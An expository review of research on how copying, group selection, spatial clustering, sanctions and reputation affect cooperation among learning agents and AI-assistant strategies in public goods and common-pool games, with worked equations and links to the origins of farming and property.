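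In the public goods game, welfare efficiency equals the share of possible contributions that players made. With groups of 64, 11% of users still had Collective instructions, but players made only 4% of the possible contributions. Even if Selfish strategies never contributed, Collective ones must have contributed less than half the time. Many Collective strategies stop contributing when too few others do, so cooperation could collapse before copying had converted every user. When the researchers mixed fixed shares of Collective and Selfish strategies without any copying, welfare among Claude and GPT strategies fell sharply at around 40% Collective, well above the 11% that remained after copying.

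If earnings had no influence on copying, Collective and Selfish instructions would each average 50%. In the public goods game with groups of 64, the Collective share fell as selection strengthened, from 23% at β = 0.25 to 11% at β = 1 and 4% at β = 4. In the common-pool game with groups of four, stronger selection cut the Collective share to 12% but raised welfare to 94%, because 87% of users had switched to Selfish strategies written by Gemini. In small groups, those strategies left enough of the resource to regrow, so a Selfish instruction doesn't always produce a cheater.

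The strategies themselves also caused some of the damage in large groups. In the common-pool game with 64 players, a group using only Gemini's Collective strategies reached just 50% of the possible welfare, even with no copying and no Selfish instructions.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in groups of four to group selection, since small groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective users and so earn a lot. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four has only Collective members, whereas a group of 64 practically never does. But in random groups of four, agents that always contribute still earn 0.5 less per round than cheaters, on average. The results also hardly changed when everyone played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out lucky and unlucky groupings. A more likely reason is that many Collective strategies respond to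 what others do. An agent that stops contributing in a group of four changes what the other three see by a third, so it may lose their contributions, whereas in a group of 64 the others barely notice.

In the study by Willis and colleagues, users copied a peer's model and instruction, but not the exact strategy that produced the peer's earnings. The study assumes that people can tell each other which assistant they use and how satisfied they are, but usually don't know its strategy. Each combination of model and instruction spread according to how well its strategies did on average, so an unusually effective cheating strategy could not spread on its own, and neither could a strategy that was unusually good at keeping cheaters in check. Policy inheritance, which passes on an agent's complete policy, could favour either kind of strategy much more strongly.

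The simulation also assumes that users choose an assistant only by its earnings, which leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Willis and colleagues present the results as showing where copying pushes a population, but not how quickly real users would get there.

### Groups that cannot grow

Those who think copying can protect cooperation can reply that these models and experiments make individuals compete with one another but give a productive group little chance to grow. In the model by Lehmann and colleagues, every group has exactly N adults in each generation, however much its members produce. Van den Berg and colleagues kept their groups at five and did not study competition between groups. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and drew new groups for every game, so the members of a successful group soon scattered among cheaters.

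Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, three of the researchers whom Lehmann and colleagues had criticised, replied in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (2011). They argue that culture usually adapts faster than genes, and that when several ways of behaving are each stable once common, fast adaptation lets neighbouring groups settle on different ones and stay different. They attribute the disagreement mainly to Lehmann and colleagues' assumptions about the speed of cultural change.

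The equations partly support this. Lehmann and colleagues assume that payoffs affect copying only weakly, and in their model contributing lowers an individual's payoff by the same amount however many others contribute. A group of contributors is therefore not stable. Punishment could make it stable, as in Henrich and Boyd's model. But in Boyd and colleagues' model, payoff-biased copying alone is not enough to make contributing stable within a group.

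Lehmann and colleagues accept that costly contributions can evolve if they allow a group to expand or make it less likely to die out. Hamon and colleagues' farming simulation meets part of this condition, because a larger harvest let more agents reproduce. However, all the agents lived in one field, so the farmers had no neighboring group of cheaters to outgrow.

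## When copying favours contributors: assortment and competition between groups

Copying can favour contributors when the food they produce mostly goes to other contributors, or when productive groups can replace unproductive ones. Neither condition held among the 512 users who copied one another's AI assistants. The farming agents all shared a single field, so no group could replace another.

### How much assortment contributors need

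Assortment can be given a number. Pick one of a contributor's groupmates at random, and let p_C be the chance that it contributes. Let p_D be the same chance for a cheater's groupmate. Assortment, r, is p_C − p_D. In the public goods game, a contributor earns on average

(k/n) × [1 + (n − 1)p_C]

and a cheater earns

1 + (k/n) × (n − 1)p_D.

Contributors therefore earn more than cheaters when

r > (n − k) / [k(n − 1)].

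With k = 2, the threshold is 1/3 for groups of four and about 0.49 for groups of 64. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, r > c/b, where c is what the giver loses by an act and b is what the others gain in total. In a group of four, the giver loses 0.5 per contribution after getting its own share back, and the other three gain 1.5 between them.

Two groups of four, with four contributors and four cheaters in all, show what the condition means:

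| Contributors in each group | r | Contributors' average | Cheaters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | −0.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 and 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With three contributors in one group and one in the other, the first group earns 7 in total and the second earns 5. Cheaters still do better on average than contributors, because one cheater is in the richer group and the lone contributor in the poorer group earns 0.5.

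### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, splits the change in the share of contributors into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. If groups are equally large and each agent leaves copies in proportion to its payoff, the equation is

w̄ Δp = Cov(w_g, p_g) + average of Cov(w, z) within each group.

Here p is the share of contributors in the population, Δp is its change after one round of copying, and w̄ is the average payoff. For each group, w_g is the average payoff and p_g is the share of contributors. Each agent's payoff is w, and z is 1 if the agent contributes and 0 if it cheats. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

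The first term is positive in the public goods game, because groups with more contributors earn more. The second is negative in any mixed group, because its cheaters earn more than its contributors.

With three contributors in one group and one in the other, the first term is 0.0625 and the second is −0.1875. They add up to −0.125. Dividing by the average payoff of 1.5 gives a change of −0.083, so contributors fall from 50% of the population to 42%. When all four contributors are in one group, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero, so contributors rise to 67%.

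A group's average payoff is 1 + (k − 1)p_g, so the condition for contributors to spread is that more than 1/k of the total variation in behaviour lies between groups. In a large population with random groups, only 1/n of the variation lies between groups. That is 25% for groups of four and 1.6% for groups of 64, while k = 2 requires more than 50%. Random grouping alone therefore cannot favour contributors when k is smaller than n.

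*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* criticises microbiologists for overlooking the second term, the advantage of selfish individuals within each group. They often explain cooperation by pointing out that cooperative groups do better than selfish ones.

### Copying rules in a single field

When all agents belong to one group, the first term is zero, and the outcome depends on how the copying rule treats differences within the group. Suppose eight agents share a field, six of them contribute, and k = 2. The contributors earn 1.5 each and the two cheaters 2.5.

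| Copying rule | Contributors after one round |
|---|---|
| Every agent that earns at least 1.4 produces one copy | 75% (unchanged) |
| Each agent compares its payoff, not rescaled, with that of a random other (β = 1) | 65% on average |
| Agents produce copies in proportion to their payoffs | 64% |
| Every agent that earns at least 2 produces one copy | 60% |

The threshold of 1.4 does not reduce the share of contributors, because the cheaters' extra reward does not affect who is copied. The threshold of 2 reduces it the most, because only cheaters reach that threshold. None of the rules increases the share of contributors, and no rule can do so in a single group if agents copy higher earners at least as readily as lower earners.

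Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, prove more generally that if defectors outperform cooperators in a well-mixed population, a whole class of learning rules puts an upper limit on how often players cooperate in the long run. The result allows players to differ in how much they contribute. It covers rules under which players look only at what others currently earn, are more likely to adopt an action when those who use it earn more, and have no built-in preference for any action. Examples include pairwise comparison and the Moran process, in which a random player adopts the action of someone chosen with a probability proportional to payoff.

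Foster and colleagues show that players can exceed this ceiling by comparing their own payoff with a target or with what the other action would have earned them. This fits the earlier example of four agents with k = 5, where an individual learner went back to contributing while agents that copied the cheater lost out. A player that copies may adopt an action that earns a high payoff for someone else but a low one for itself.

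### What this implies for the farming simulation

Hamon and colleagues do not analyse their inheritance rule this way, so what follows is an inference from how the rule works.

Their rule resembles the thresholds in the table, so it can favour farmers only if farmers are more likely than cheaters to reach the upper threshold. That requires some assortment inside the field.

Random starting positions make such assortment harder, because a new agent is no more likely to begin an episode beside its parent than beside a cheater. Agents might still sort themselves during the episode.

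With several fields, the same inheritance rule could protect farming much better. Suppose one field has three contributors and one cheater, and another has four cheaters. In the first field, each contributor earns 1.5 and the cheater earns 2.5. In the second, everyone earns 1. With a threshold of 1.4, the first field doubles to six contributors and two cheaters, while the second doesn't grow. Contributors rise from 38% of all agents to 50%, even though the first field's cheater also reproduces. If agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, contributors would rise only to 41%.

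A threshold removes the cheater's advantage within a productive field but still limits growth in an unproductive one. The farmers could keep multiplying only if their copies had somewhere to go once the first field was full, such as the cheaters' field. Leibo and colleagues' islands had a similar layout, but agents of the same species moved between islands instead of one group replacing another. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding competing communities to their simulation.

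### Groups that grow and split

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model of such competition in 2006. A population consists of m groups with at most N members each. A contributor pays c to give its groupmates a total benefit of b. The model repeats these steps:

1. One agent from the whole population reproduces, and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen. The copy usually joins its parent's group, but with a small probability λ it moves to another.
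2. If the group is now too large, it splits in two with a small probability q, and a random group dies out to make room.
3. If the group is too large but doesn't split, one of its members dies at random.

Cheaters reproduce faster within a group, but groups of contributors grow faster and split more often. When groups are large and numerous, and splitting and migration are rare, selection favours contributors if

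b/c > 1 + N/m + λ/q.

A single contributor then has a better chance of taking over the population than an agent whose behaviour makes no difference to payoffs. With 100 groups of 10 and no migration, the benefit has to be only 1.1 times the cost for this to happen. If migrations are as common as splits, the benefit has to be 2.1 times the cost, because cheaters can enter groups of contributors.

In the public goods game with k = 2, b/c is 3 for groups of four and about 2.03 for groups of 64. If there are very many groups, contributors could therefore withstand roughly two migrations per split in groups of four and roughly one in groups of 64. Group size matters much less here than in the study of 512 users because successful groups stay together and produce new groups.

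Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a distinct process. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues disagreed in *Group selection and kin selection* (2007) and derived the same condition from kin selection, the theory that helping can evolve when it benefits relatives. Splits and migrations are so rare in the model that, by the time one happens, all members of a group descend from a single ancestor. Each group is therefore all contributors or all cheaters, which is the highest possible assortment.

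Lehmann also led the 2008 study in which payoff-biased copying never favoured contributors. In that model, contributors raise the payoffs of groupmates who compete with them to be copied. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, by contrast, whole groups compete for places in the population, so helping a groupmate also helps the contributor's group replace others.

Cheaters can survive competition between groups. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* describes a model in which groups with more cooperators are more likely to survive, but cheaters reproduce faster within each group. In some cases, cooperators survive in the long run only if cheaters appear. The paper compares this to a division of labour, where behaviour that looks like cheating can benefit the group.

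### Selection at two levels among learning agents

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested both assortment and group-level selection with reinforcement learners. They trained 50 agents in Clean Up and in Harvest, which works much like the Commons Harvest game described earlier, with five agents playing in each episode. Each policy learned from its agent's own rewards, and over a longer period, agents with high rewards passed their policy networks on to others.

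This is similar to the farming simulation's policy inheritance, and it did not produce cooperation by itself. Agents ended with a total reward of about zero in Clean Up and 400 in Harvest, which is what they get if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. But the agents started untrained, so they may never have discovered cooperation.

The researchers then gave agents a second, much smaller network. It took in the recent rewards of all five players and produced an extra reward, which the agent's policy learned to pursue along with the apples. This network could, for example, reward an agent when others ate. The reward networks changed only through random mutation and selection, not through reinforcement learning.

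| Who played together | Reward network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random agents | None | Poor in both games |
| Agents of similar cooperativeness | None | No better |
| Random agents | One per agent, selected on that agent's reward | No better in Clean Up, moderately better in Harvest |
| Agents of similar cooperativeness | One per agent, selected on that agent's reward | High in both games |
| Random agents | Shared by all five, selected on the group's total reward | High in both games |

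To group similar agents in Clean Up, the researchers ranked them by how long they had cleaned in the last episode. In Harvest, the researchers counted an agent as cooperative if it had earned less than the group's average.

Assortment matched cleaners with other cleaners, but it had no effect without a reward network. A likely reason is that the better partners came only in the next episode, while the policy learned from rewards within the current one. Within an episode, an agent still earned more by leaving the cleaning to others, so learning could remove the habit of cleaning before selection could spread it. Inherited farming policies have the same weakness, because each new agent keeps learning from its own rewards.

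The shared reward networks let group-level selection work even though the groups were random. All five players had the same network, so no player could gain an advantage by having a more selfish one. Wang and colleagues point out that this isn't standard multilevel selection, because policies were constantly paired with different reward networks. The agents also knew exactly how much reward the others received, which is unrealistic in many settings.

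### Copying between neighbours on a grid

When agents on a grid both play with and copy their neighbours, assortment can arise without anyone sorting the agents. An agent that copies a contributing neighbour becomes a contributor beside it, so clusters form. Contributors inside a cluster benefit from one another's work, while cheaters can exploit only those at its edge.

Three papers compare such copying with individual learning in spatial public goods games: *TUC-PPO* (2025), *GRPO-GCC* (2025) and *MAPPO-LCR* (2025). Each introduces a new training method that rewards or requires cooperation, but the results below are for the ordinary methods used as comparisons. The copiers followed the same kind of pairwise rule as the 512 users. The policy gradient methods were PPO, which was also used to train the farming agents, and two related methods.

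| Study | Multiplier | Copying neighbours | Q-learning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TUC-PPO* | 3.3 | No cooperation | Some cooperation | No cooperation |
| *GRPO-GCC* | 4.0 | Under 60%, in clusters | About 41%, no clear clusters | No cooperation |
| *MAPPO-LCR* | 4.4 | High but incomplete | Mixed | No cooperation |

In *TUC-PPO*, copying sustained some cooperation once the multiplier was above about 3.7, but in random groups of five, copying would eliminate contributors at any multiplier below five. Copying neighbours can therefore do better than individual learning if contributions are productive enough for clusters to survive. The policy gradient results are weaker evidence, since researchers have less reason to tune a method they want to improve on.

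Q-learners can also do better if they see more of their surroundings. In the earlier study of 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, cooperation appeared at a multiplier of only 3.29. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that those learners could compare the numbers of contributors and cheaters around them. In many other studies, learners see only their own last action.

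According to the review, clusters protect cooperation among reinforcement learners only if the neighbours each agent plays with overlap with those it learns from. If agents played with their neighbours but copied high earners from anywhere on the grid, a contributor's copies would be scattered among cheaters. The farming agents' random starting positions could have a similar effect.

Clusters of cooperators also look different when agents learn alone. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, found that Q-learning cooperators formed less compact clusters, with more ragged edges, than cooperators in earlier studies of copying. Small groups of defectors often persisted inside these clusters. A Q-learner surrounded by cooperators can still discover defection for itself, but a pure copier cannot, because it has no defector to copy.

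### When agents can move

Agents stayed in place in the studies above, but in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025), they could move around a partly empty grid of 100 × 100 cells. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned 1.4 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. Agents used Q-learning to choose between copying their most successful neighbour and trying to move to a random adjacent empty cell.

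At most densities and speeds, cooperation disappeared. The agents that chose to move were mostly defectors. When one reached a cluster of cooperators, it earned more than they did. The cooperators around it then copied it, and defection spread through the cluster.

Cooperation survived best when movement rarely succeeded and about 59% of the cells were occupied, which is roughly the density at which occupied cells begin to connect across the whole grid. Under these conditions, cooperators could form clusters before many defectors reached them.

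Mangold and colleagues then added a third action, persisting, in which an agent kept both its place and its current behaviour. Cooperation appeared in conditions where it had previously died out. Persisting cooperators surrounded the copiers and shielded them from successful defectors whom the copiers might otherwise have imitated. The persisting agents also benefited from living among cooperators. A population may therefore do better if some of its contributors don't copy at all.

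Agents can also form clusters by learning where to go. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed 448 contributors and 192 cheaters on a ring of 64 patches. Contributors produced a resource that spread to neighbouring patches, and every agent consumed it. Agents could not switch between contributing and cheating, but they could learn whether to stay, move left or move right. They had no information about which neighbours contributed.

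When only the contributors learned, they gathered where the resource was plentiful. Their numbers varied from patch to patch about 25 times as much as under random placement. When cheaters learned too, the clusters were weaker. Zhang and Zhao traced the clustering to a preference for richer neighbouring patches. When they removed that preference, the clustering disappeared.

When only contributors learned, clustering reduced total welfare by 20% compared with random movement. The total benefit from the resource rose by about 2%, but losses from crowding more than doubled. Much of the fall in welfare disappeared when the researchers penalised agents during training for the crowding they caused others. Because agents could not change type, the experiment doesn't show whether clusters would have stopped cheating from spreading.

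### Choosing partners

Agents that stay in place can still increase assortment by choosing whom to play with. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) gave each of 900 agents on a grid one neural network for choosing whether to cooperate and another for choosing which of its four neighbours to play with. Two neighbours played only if both agreed to. Payoffs were the same as in Mangold and colleagues' study, except that the defector's payoff against a cooperator, b, varied.

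These agents maintained full cooperation until b exceeded 1.2. In a comparison where agents copied successful neighbours and could not refuse to play, only 54% cooperated at b = 1.1. During the first ten training episodes, neighbouring cooperators played each other 77% of the time, while neighbouring defectors did so only 45% of the time. Agents at the edge of a cluster tended to avoid the defectors next to them, so defecting earned less and some defectors switched to cooperation.

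Choosing partners did not always sustain cooperation. As b rose from 1.20 to 1.26, cooperation fell from 99% to 29%. Agents that saw only their neighbours' behaviour in the current round also cooperated much less than those that remembered four rounds.

Partner choice may not explain the whole advantage over copying. During training, Ren and Zeng also let agents compare their payoff with the other action's average payoff across the population, so the agents didn't learn only from their own rewards. But agents that learned only whether to cooperate, not whom to play with, did worse than those that learned both.

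## The case for sanctions, reputation and exclusion

An agent that refuses to play with a cheater makes cheating less rewarding. A group can go further by fining cheaters, shutting them out of the harvest or telling others what they did. Supporters of this approach expect cheating to stop once it no longer earns more than cooperating. This should largely hold whether agents learn from their own rewards, copy one another or inherit their policies, because all of these processes tend to favour whatever earns more.

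### How large the penalty has to be

In the public goods game, an agent saves 1 − k/n by cheating. If a cheater pays a penalty P with probability q, contributing is the better choice when

qP > 1 − k/n.

With k = 2, a fine of 2 deters cheating only if agents fine a cheater more than 25% of the time in a group of four and more than 48% of the time in a group of 64. Cheating never saves an agent more than 1, so a fine of slightly more than 1 works in a group of any size if cheaters are always fined. Fining contributors by mistake weakens the deterrent, which depends on the probability q of fining a cheater minus the probability e of fining a contributor.

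Agents that copy high earners need a larger penalty. They compare themselves with a cheater in their own group, who earns 1 more than they do, so qP must exceed 1 whatever the group size.

Exclusion takes away the cheater's share of the pool. If everyone else contributes, the chance of exclusion must exceed the threshold given earlier for assortment (1/3 for groups of four with k = 2) to deter cheating, since exclusion and assortment both direct the benefits of contributing toward contributors.

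When many agents free-ride, the effect of exclusion depends on what happens to the shares they lose. If those shares go to waste and k = 2, even certain exclusion deters an agent from free-riding only when more than half the group contributes, counting the agent itself. If contributors divide the shares among themselves, a lone contributor that can exclude everyone else gets back 2 for the 1 it put in, so it has a reason to contribute even if nobody else does.

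### Punishment as a public good

An agent that punishes others loses time or reward by doing so. Suppose an agent gives up 0.5 of reward to punish a cheater, who then goes back to contributing. Each contribution brings every member k/n, so the punisher recovers the 0.5 after one round in a group of four, but only after 16 rounds in a group of 64. A member that leaves the punishing to someone else gets the same benefit without giving up anything.

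The second-order free-rider problem is that a group can lose its punishers the same way it would otherwise lose its contributors, and then cheating again earns more reward than contributing. Reporting cheaters does not help if no agent acts on the reports, because the expected penalty is still zero.

In Henrich and Boyd's model, a slight tendency to conform is enough to keep agents punishing. Other solutions give the punisher something in return.

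### Removing rivals from the commons

An agent can benefit directly from driving others away if they compete for the same food. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) studied this in a game where apples regrow much as they do in Commons Harvest, so a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent learned separately, using Q-learning with a neural network.

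The agents could fire a beam that removed a rival from the game for 25 steps. The hit itself did not change either agent's reward, but the target lost time it could have spent eating, and the shooter lost some time aiming.

A single agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases:

1. **Naivety.** For about 900 episodes, agents wandered around and ate what they found. Apples stayed plentiful, and the agents stopped using the beam because they got nothing from it.
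2. **Tragedy.** The agents then became efficient harvesters and used up the apples halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
3. **Maturity.** From about episode 1,500, agents learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and later did so even when apples were common. The harvest recovered to slightly more than its original level.

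Fighting helped because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably. But agents had reason to remove restrained rivals as well as greedy ones, so the beam limited harvesting without giving any agent an incentive to hold back.

The agents also fought more than was good for the group. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to use it. But the average reward was highest when seven agents had policies that did not use the beam.

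Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. This agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. It collected more apples than the others, which generally stripped the rest of the map. With the territory to itself, it would have suffered the whole loss from overharvesting there.

In another experiment, all agents had the beam, and walls divided the map into regions. Rewards were more unequal on maps whose regions were easier to defend. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the reward for a long time, and on one map the others never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps that were hard to defend.

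These are early results with an older learning algorithm, but Willis and colleagues' larger groups of PPO agents also overharvested.

In the farming simulation, the protect action is a much weaker form of exclusion, because it lasts one step instead of 25. Researchers could make protection last longer and see whether farming then appears in groups of more than five. If it did, secure access to one's own crop would be an alternative to inheritance.

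### Farming and private property

The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi proposed in 2013 that farming and private property developed together. Early hunter-gatherers almost certainly shared much of their food, and under the same sharing rules, a farmer's work clearing and planting land would have mostly benefited others. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary (2013), property rights gave people a reason to farm, and farming gave them crops, dwellings and animals that they could mark off and defend.

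In Hamon and colleagues' account, cultivation survives because new agents inherit the skills and habits of successful farmers. Bowles and Choi (2019) argue in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* that skill was not the main obstacle. They point out that foragers were experts on plants and animals, yet farming arose independently perhaps a dozen times at most. They also cite twentieth-century foragers, including the !Kung in Botswana and the Batek in Malaysia, among whom free-riders claimed part of what would-be farmers produced.

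In their model, people either forage or farm, and they follow one of two rules for dividing food. Bowles and Choi (2018) explain the rules in lecture slides with almost the same title:

- **Bourgeois** people keep what they possess and respect the possessions of others, unless it is unclear who owns something.
- **Civic** people share with everyone except those who have refused to share in the past, and fight those people for their food.

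Civic foragers therefore punish anyone who hoards. This supports sharing, but it also makes it hard for the first farmer to keep a crop.

A simple example shows why one farmer cannot easily change the system alone. Suppose a crop costs 1 to grow and is worth 3, while foraging earns 1. A farmer keeps the whole crop if the people it meets respect property, and otherwise loses half. If a share β of the population respects property, farming earns on average

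3β + 1.5(1 − β) − 1 = 0.5 + 1.5β.

Farming is better than foraging only if β is above 1/3. Below that share, would-be farmers go back to foraging. Respecting property also has a threshold, because it benefits an individual only when enough others do the same. A population of foragers who share and a population of farmers who own property are therefore both stable, and moving from one to the other takes a rare run of chance changes.

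Bowles and Choi suggest that a steadier climate made this easier by letting some foragers settle in one place. Settled foragers could own dwellings, stores or fishing sites before anyone farmed. Where the land was suitable, farming could follow even if it produced no more food per hour of work, because clear ownership reduced damaging fights.

This account also conflicts with the farming simulation on the role of scarcity. The simulated agents discovered farming only where wild food was scarce, but Bowles and Choi cite evidence that the first farming followed long periods of stable or falling population, and that some of it began in places rich in resources.

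*Analyzing the parameters that made societies likely to adopt agriculture* (Packham, 2015) describes a replication of the 2013 model in which British researchers ran a million simulations with different settings. Farming emerged when people lived in small, but not too small, groups with farming-friendly property rights and rarely experimented with new behaviour. When people experimented a lot, the share of farmers settled at about half because people kept switching. The rates of migration and of conflict between groups made little difference. These results are evidence about how the model works, not about whether early farmers lived this way.

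Communal ownership can also exclude outsiders. Le Rossignol, Lowes and Montero (2026) found that communal land rights have been more common across societies than private ones. They were more likely where soil had to lie fallow for longer, which made land harder to protect. Members of a community can share the effort of keeping outsiders away, but they may still free-ride on one another's work.

The inequality on Perolat and colleagues' walled maps has a historical parallel. *The economics of early inequality* describes a shift between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago from egalitarian bands of foragers to societies whose elites controlled access to land. But farming didn't necessarily make people unequal immediately. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* used the sizes of homes to estimate wealth over the 2,000 years after people in different regions began to farm,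 and identified conditions under which wealth remained equal.

### Paying agents to punish

A more direct solution to the second-order problem is to let the punisher keep the fine. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) builds this into a game in which eight agents eat berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, all other berries become worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it hard to learn which berry caused the drop.

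In some runs, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one was marked with a colour that the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Punishing therefore raised an agent's score overall as long as more than 57% of its hits were on marked targets.

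Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when there was a taboo. They first got better at punishing marked agents, then began to avoid the berry. The penalty came much sooner than the effects of the poison, so agents could more easily connect it with the berry.

Köster and colleagues then added a "silly rule", a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Agents broke the rules more often at first and so got more practice at punishing. Later, they ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with only one taboo, even though there were twice as many to avoid. They also spent less time poisoned. But the group's total reward was higher only during the middle of training, perhaps because following and enforcing a useless rule itself reduces reward.

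The study shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule and that enforcement can teach others to follow it. It is weaker evidence about free-riding, because berries were plentiful and an agent that ate poison mainly harmed itself. The researchers also chose the rules, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. On a farm, the same design would need a reliable way to mark agents that eat without working, and a fine large enough to make up for the reward that punishers lose by catching them.

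### Learning norms from public sanctions

Agents can also learn what to punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave each agent a second neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what another agent has been doing. This network learns from a public record of every opportunity one agent had to punish another, including those it chose not to take.

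The agents then received an extra reward for punishing in line with the group:

- +α for punishing when the network gave at least a 50% chance that the group would disapprove
- −β for punishing when it gave a lower chance
- 0 for not punishing

In most experiments β was twice α, so punishing the wrong agent cost more than punishing the right one earned.

Vinitsky and colleagues used two games that require agents both to work and to agree on what work to do. One was a three-colour version of the berry-planting game described earlier. The other was a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if agents clean one kind more than the other. An agent's colour showed what work it had done last, and agents that had just eaten usually turned grey. An agent hit twice in quick succession lost 10 points and was removed for 25 steps.

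Groups with the new network agreed on one kind of work more often and earned more in both games, even after subtracting penalties. The improvement came from whom they punished, since they did not punish less than ordinary learners. In the berry game, free-riders and agents that planted the wrong colour were more likely to be punished.

But the agents sometimes enforced a bad choice. Half of them preferred red berries and half preferred green, yet some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant blue and punish free-riders early in training, the networks learned to treat planting blue as approved behavior. From then on, planting anything else risked a penalty. Sanctions can keep a practice stable whether or not it is useful, so groups that use them also need a way to change a rule that no longer helps.

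When few agents free-ride, punishing them takes little effort, but learning agents may also find it harder to remember what to punish. The researchers had to stop the prediction networks from learning after 50 million steps, because otherwise the early gains soon faded. They aren't sure why, but one possibility is that once agents stop free-riding, the network gets no more examples of it and forgets that the group disapproves.

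Agents that learned only from the punishments they observed earned more than ordinary learners but less than agents with access to the public record of every sanction.

The extra reward solves the second-order problem only for agents that receive it. Vinitsky and colleagues did not add a selfish agent that left punishing to others. If agents passed on their policies and motives according to how much they ate, such an agent might leave more copies than the punishers, because the extra reward does not produce food.

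### Refusing to help cheaters

Punishment can also benefit the punisher. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those with a good reputation and refuse to help the rest. Suppose helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b. Refusing therefore saves the donor c. If a good reputation raises an agent's chance of receiving help by q, the agent gains from being helpful when qb > c.

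Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, tested this with 50 Q-learners, of whom 45 belonged to a majority group and five to a minority. With b = 10 and c = 1, a good reputation had to raise the chance of receiving help by more than 10 percentage points. Each simulation used a fixed social norm to decide what reputation a donor deserved:

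| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern-Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The last column shows how each norm deals with the second-order problem. Under Image Score, an agent that refuses to help a cheater damages its own reputation. Under Stern-Judging, an agent that refuses earns a good reputation and keeps the payoff it would have given up by helping, while an agent that goes on helping cheaters gets a bad reputation.

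Populations under Stern-Judging learned to cooperate at high levels, and both groups earned similar amounts. The results were less fair when Smit and Santos used Stern-Judging within groups and Image Score between groups. Some populations still cooperated fairly, but in many others only the majority received the benefits. A norm can therefore produce a lot of cooperation without benefiting every agent.

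The learning rule made the task easier than it would be on a farm. It credited any help an agent received to that agent's last action in the same kind of encounter, so the agent did not have to discover the connection. Agents also helped in pairs, so refusing a cheater harmed nobody else.

Agents trading in pairs can limit their losses even without reputations. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) had four agents gather two kinds of food and spend each night around a campfire. Agents earned ten times as much reward per step when they ate both kinds together. They learned to trade by putting down half a unit, swapping places and picking up what their partner had left. Small portions limit what a dishonest partner can take. However, the agents could not punish one another and did not always stop a third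 agent from taking the food.

### Reputation in larger populations

More recent studies put reputation into games with thousands of learners. Xie and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, placed 40,000 agents on a grid, where each took part in five public goods games with its neighbours. Every agent had a reputation R between 1 and 10, and learned from the reward

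(1 − η) × game payoff + η × R,

where η is the weight of reputation. Contributing raised R by δ(1 − R/10), and cheating lowered it by δR/10. With δ = 2, an agent with a reputation of 9 gained only 0.2 by contributing but lost 1.8 by cheating.

An agent that contributes has a reputation δ points higher in the next round than if it had cheated, except near the limits of the scale. In each round after that, 80% of the remaining difference carries over. With δ = 2, this adds up to 10η in extra reward before discounting. Cooperation rose substantially, although some agents kept switching between contributing and cheating and had middling reputations.

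Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, also made reputation part of the reward, in a Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid. Agents explored more when their reputation was lower than their neighbours' and less when it was higher. For example, if the usual exploration rate is 1% and the effect is at its strongest, an agent half the reputation scale below its neighbours explores about 8% of the time, and one equally far above them about 0.1%. Agents with a poor record therefore get more chances to discover cooperation, and reliable cooperators make fewer random defections.

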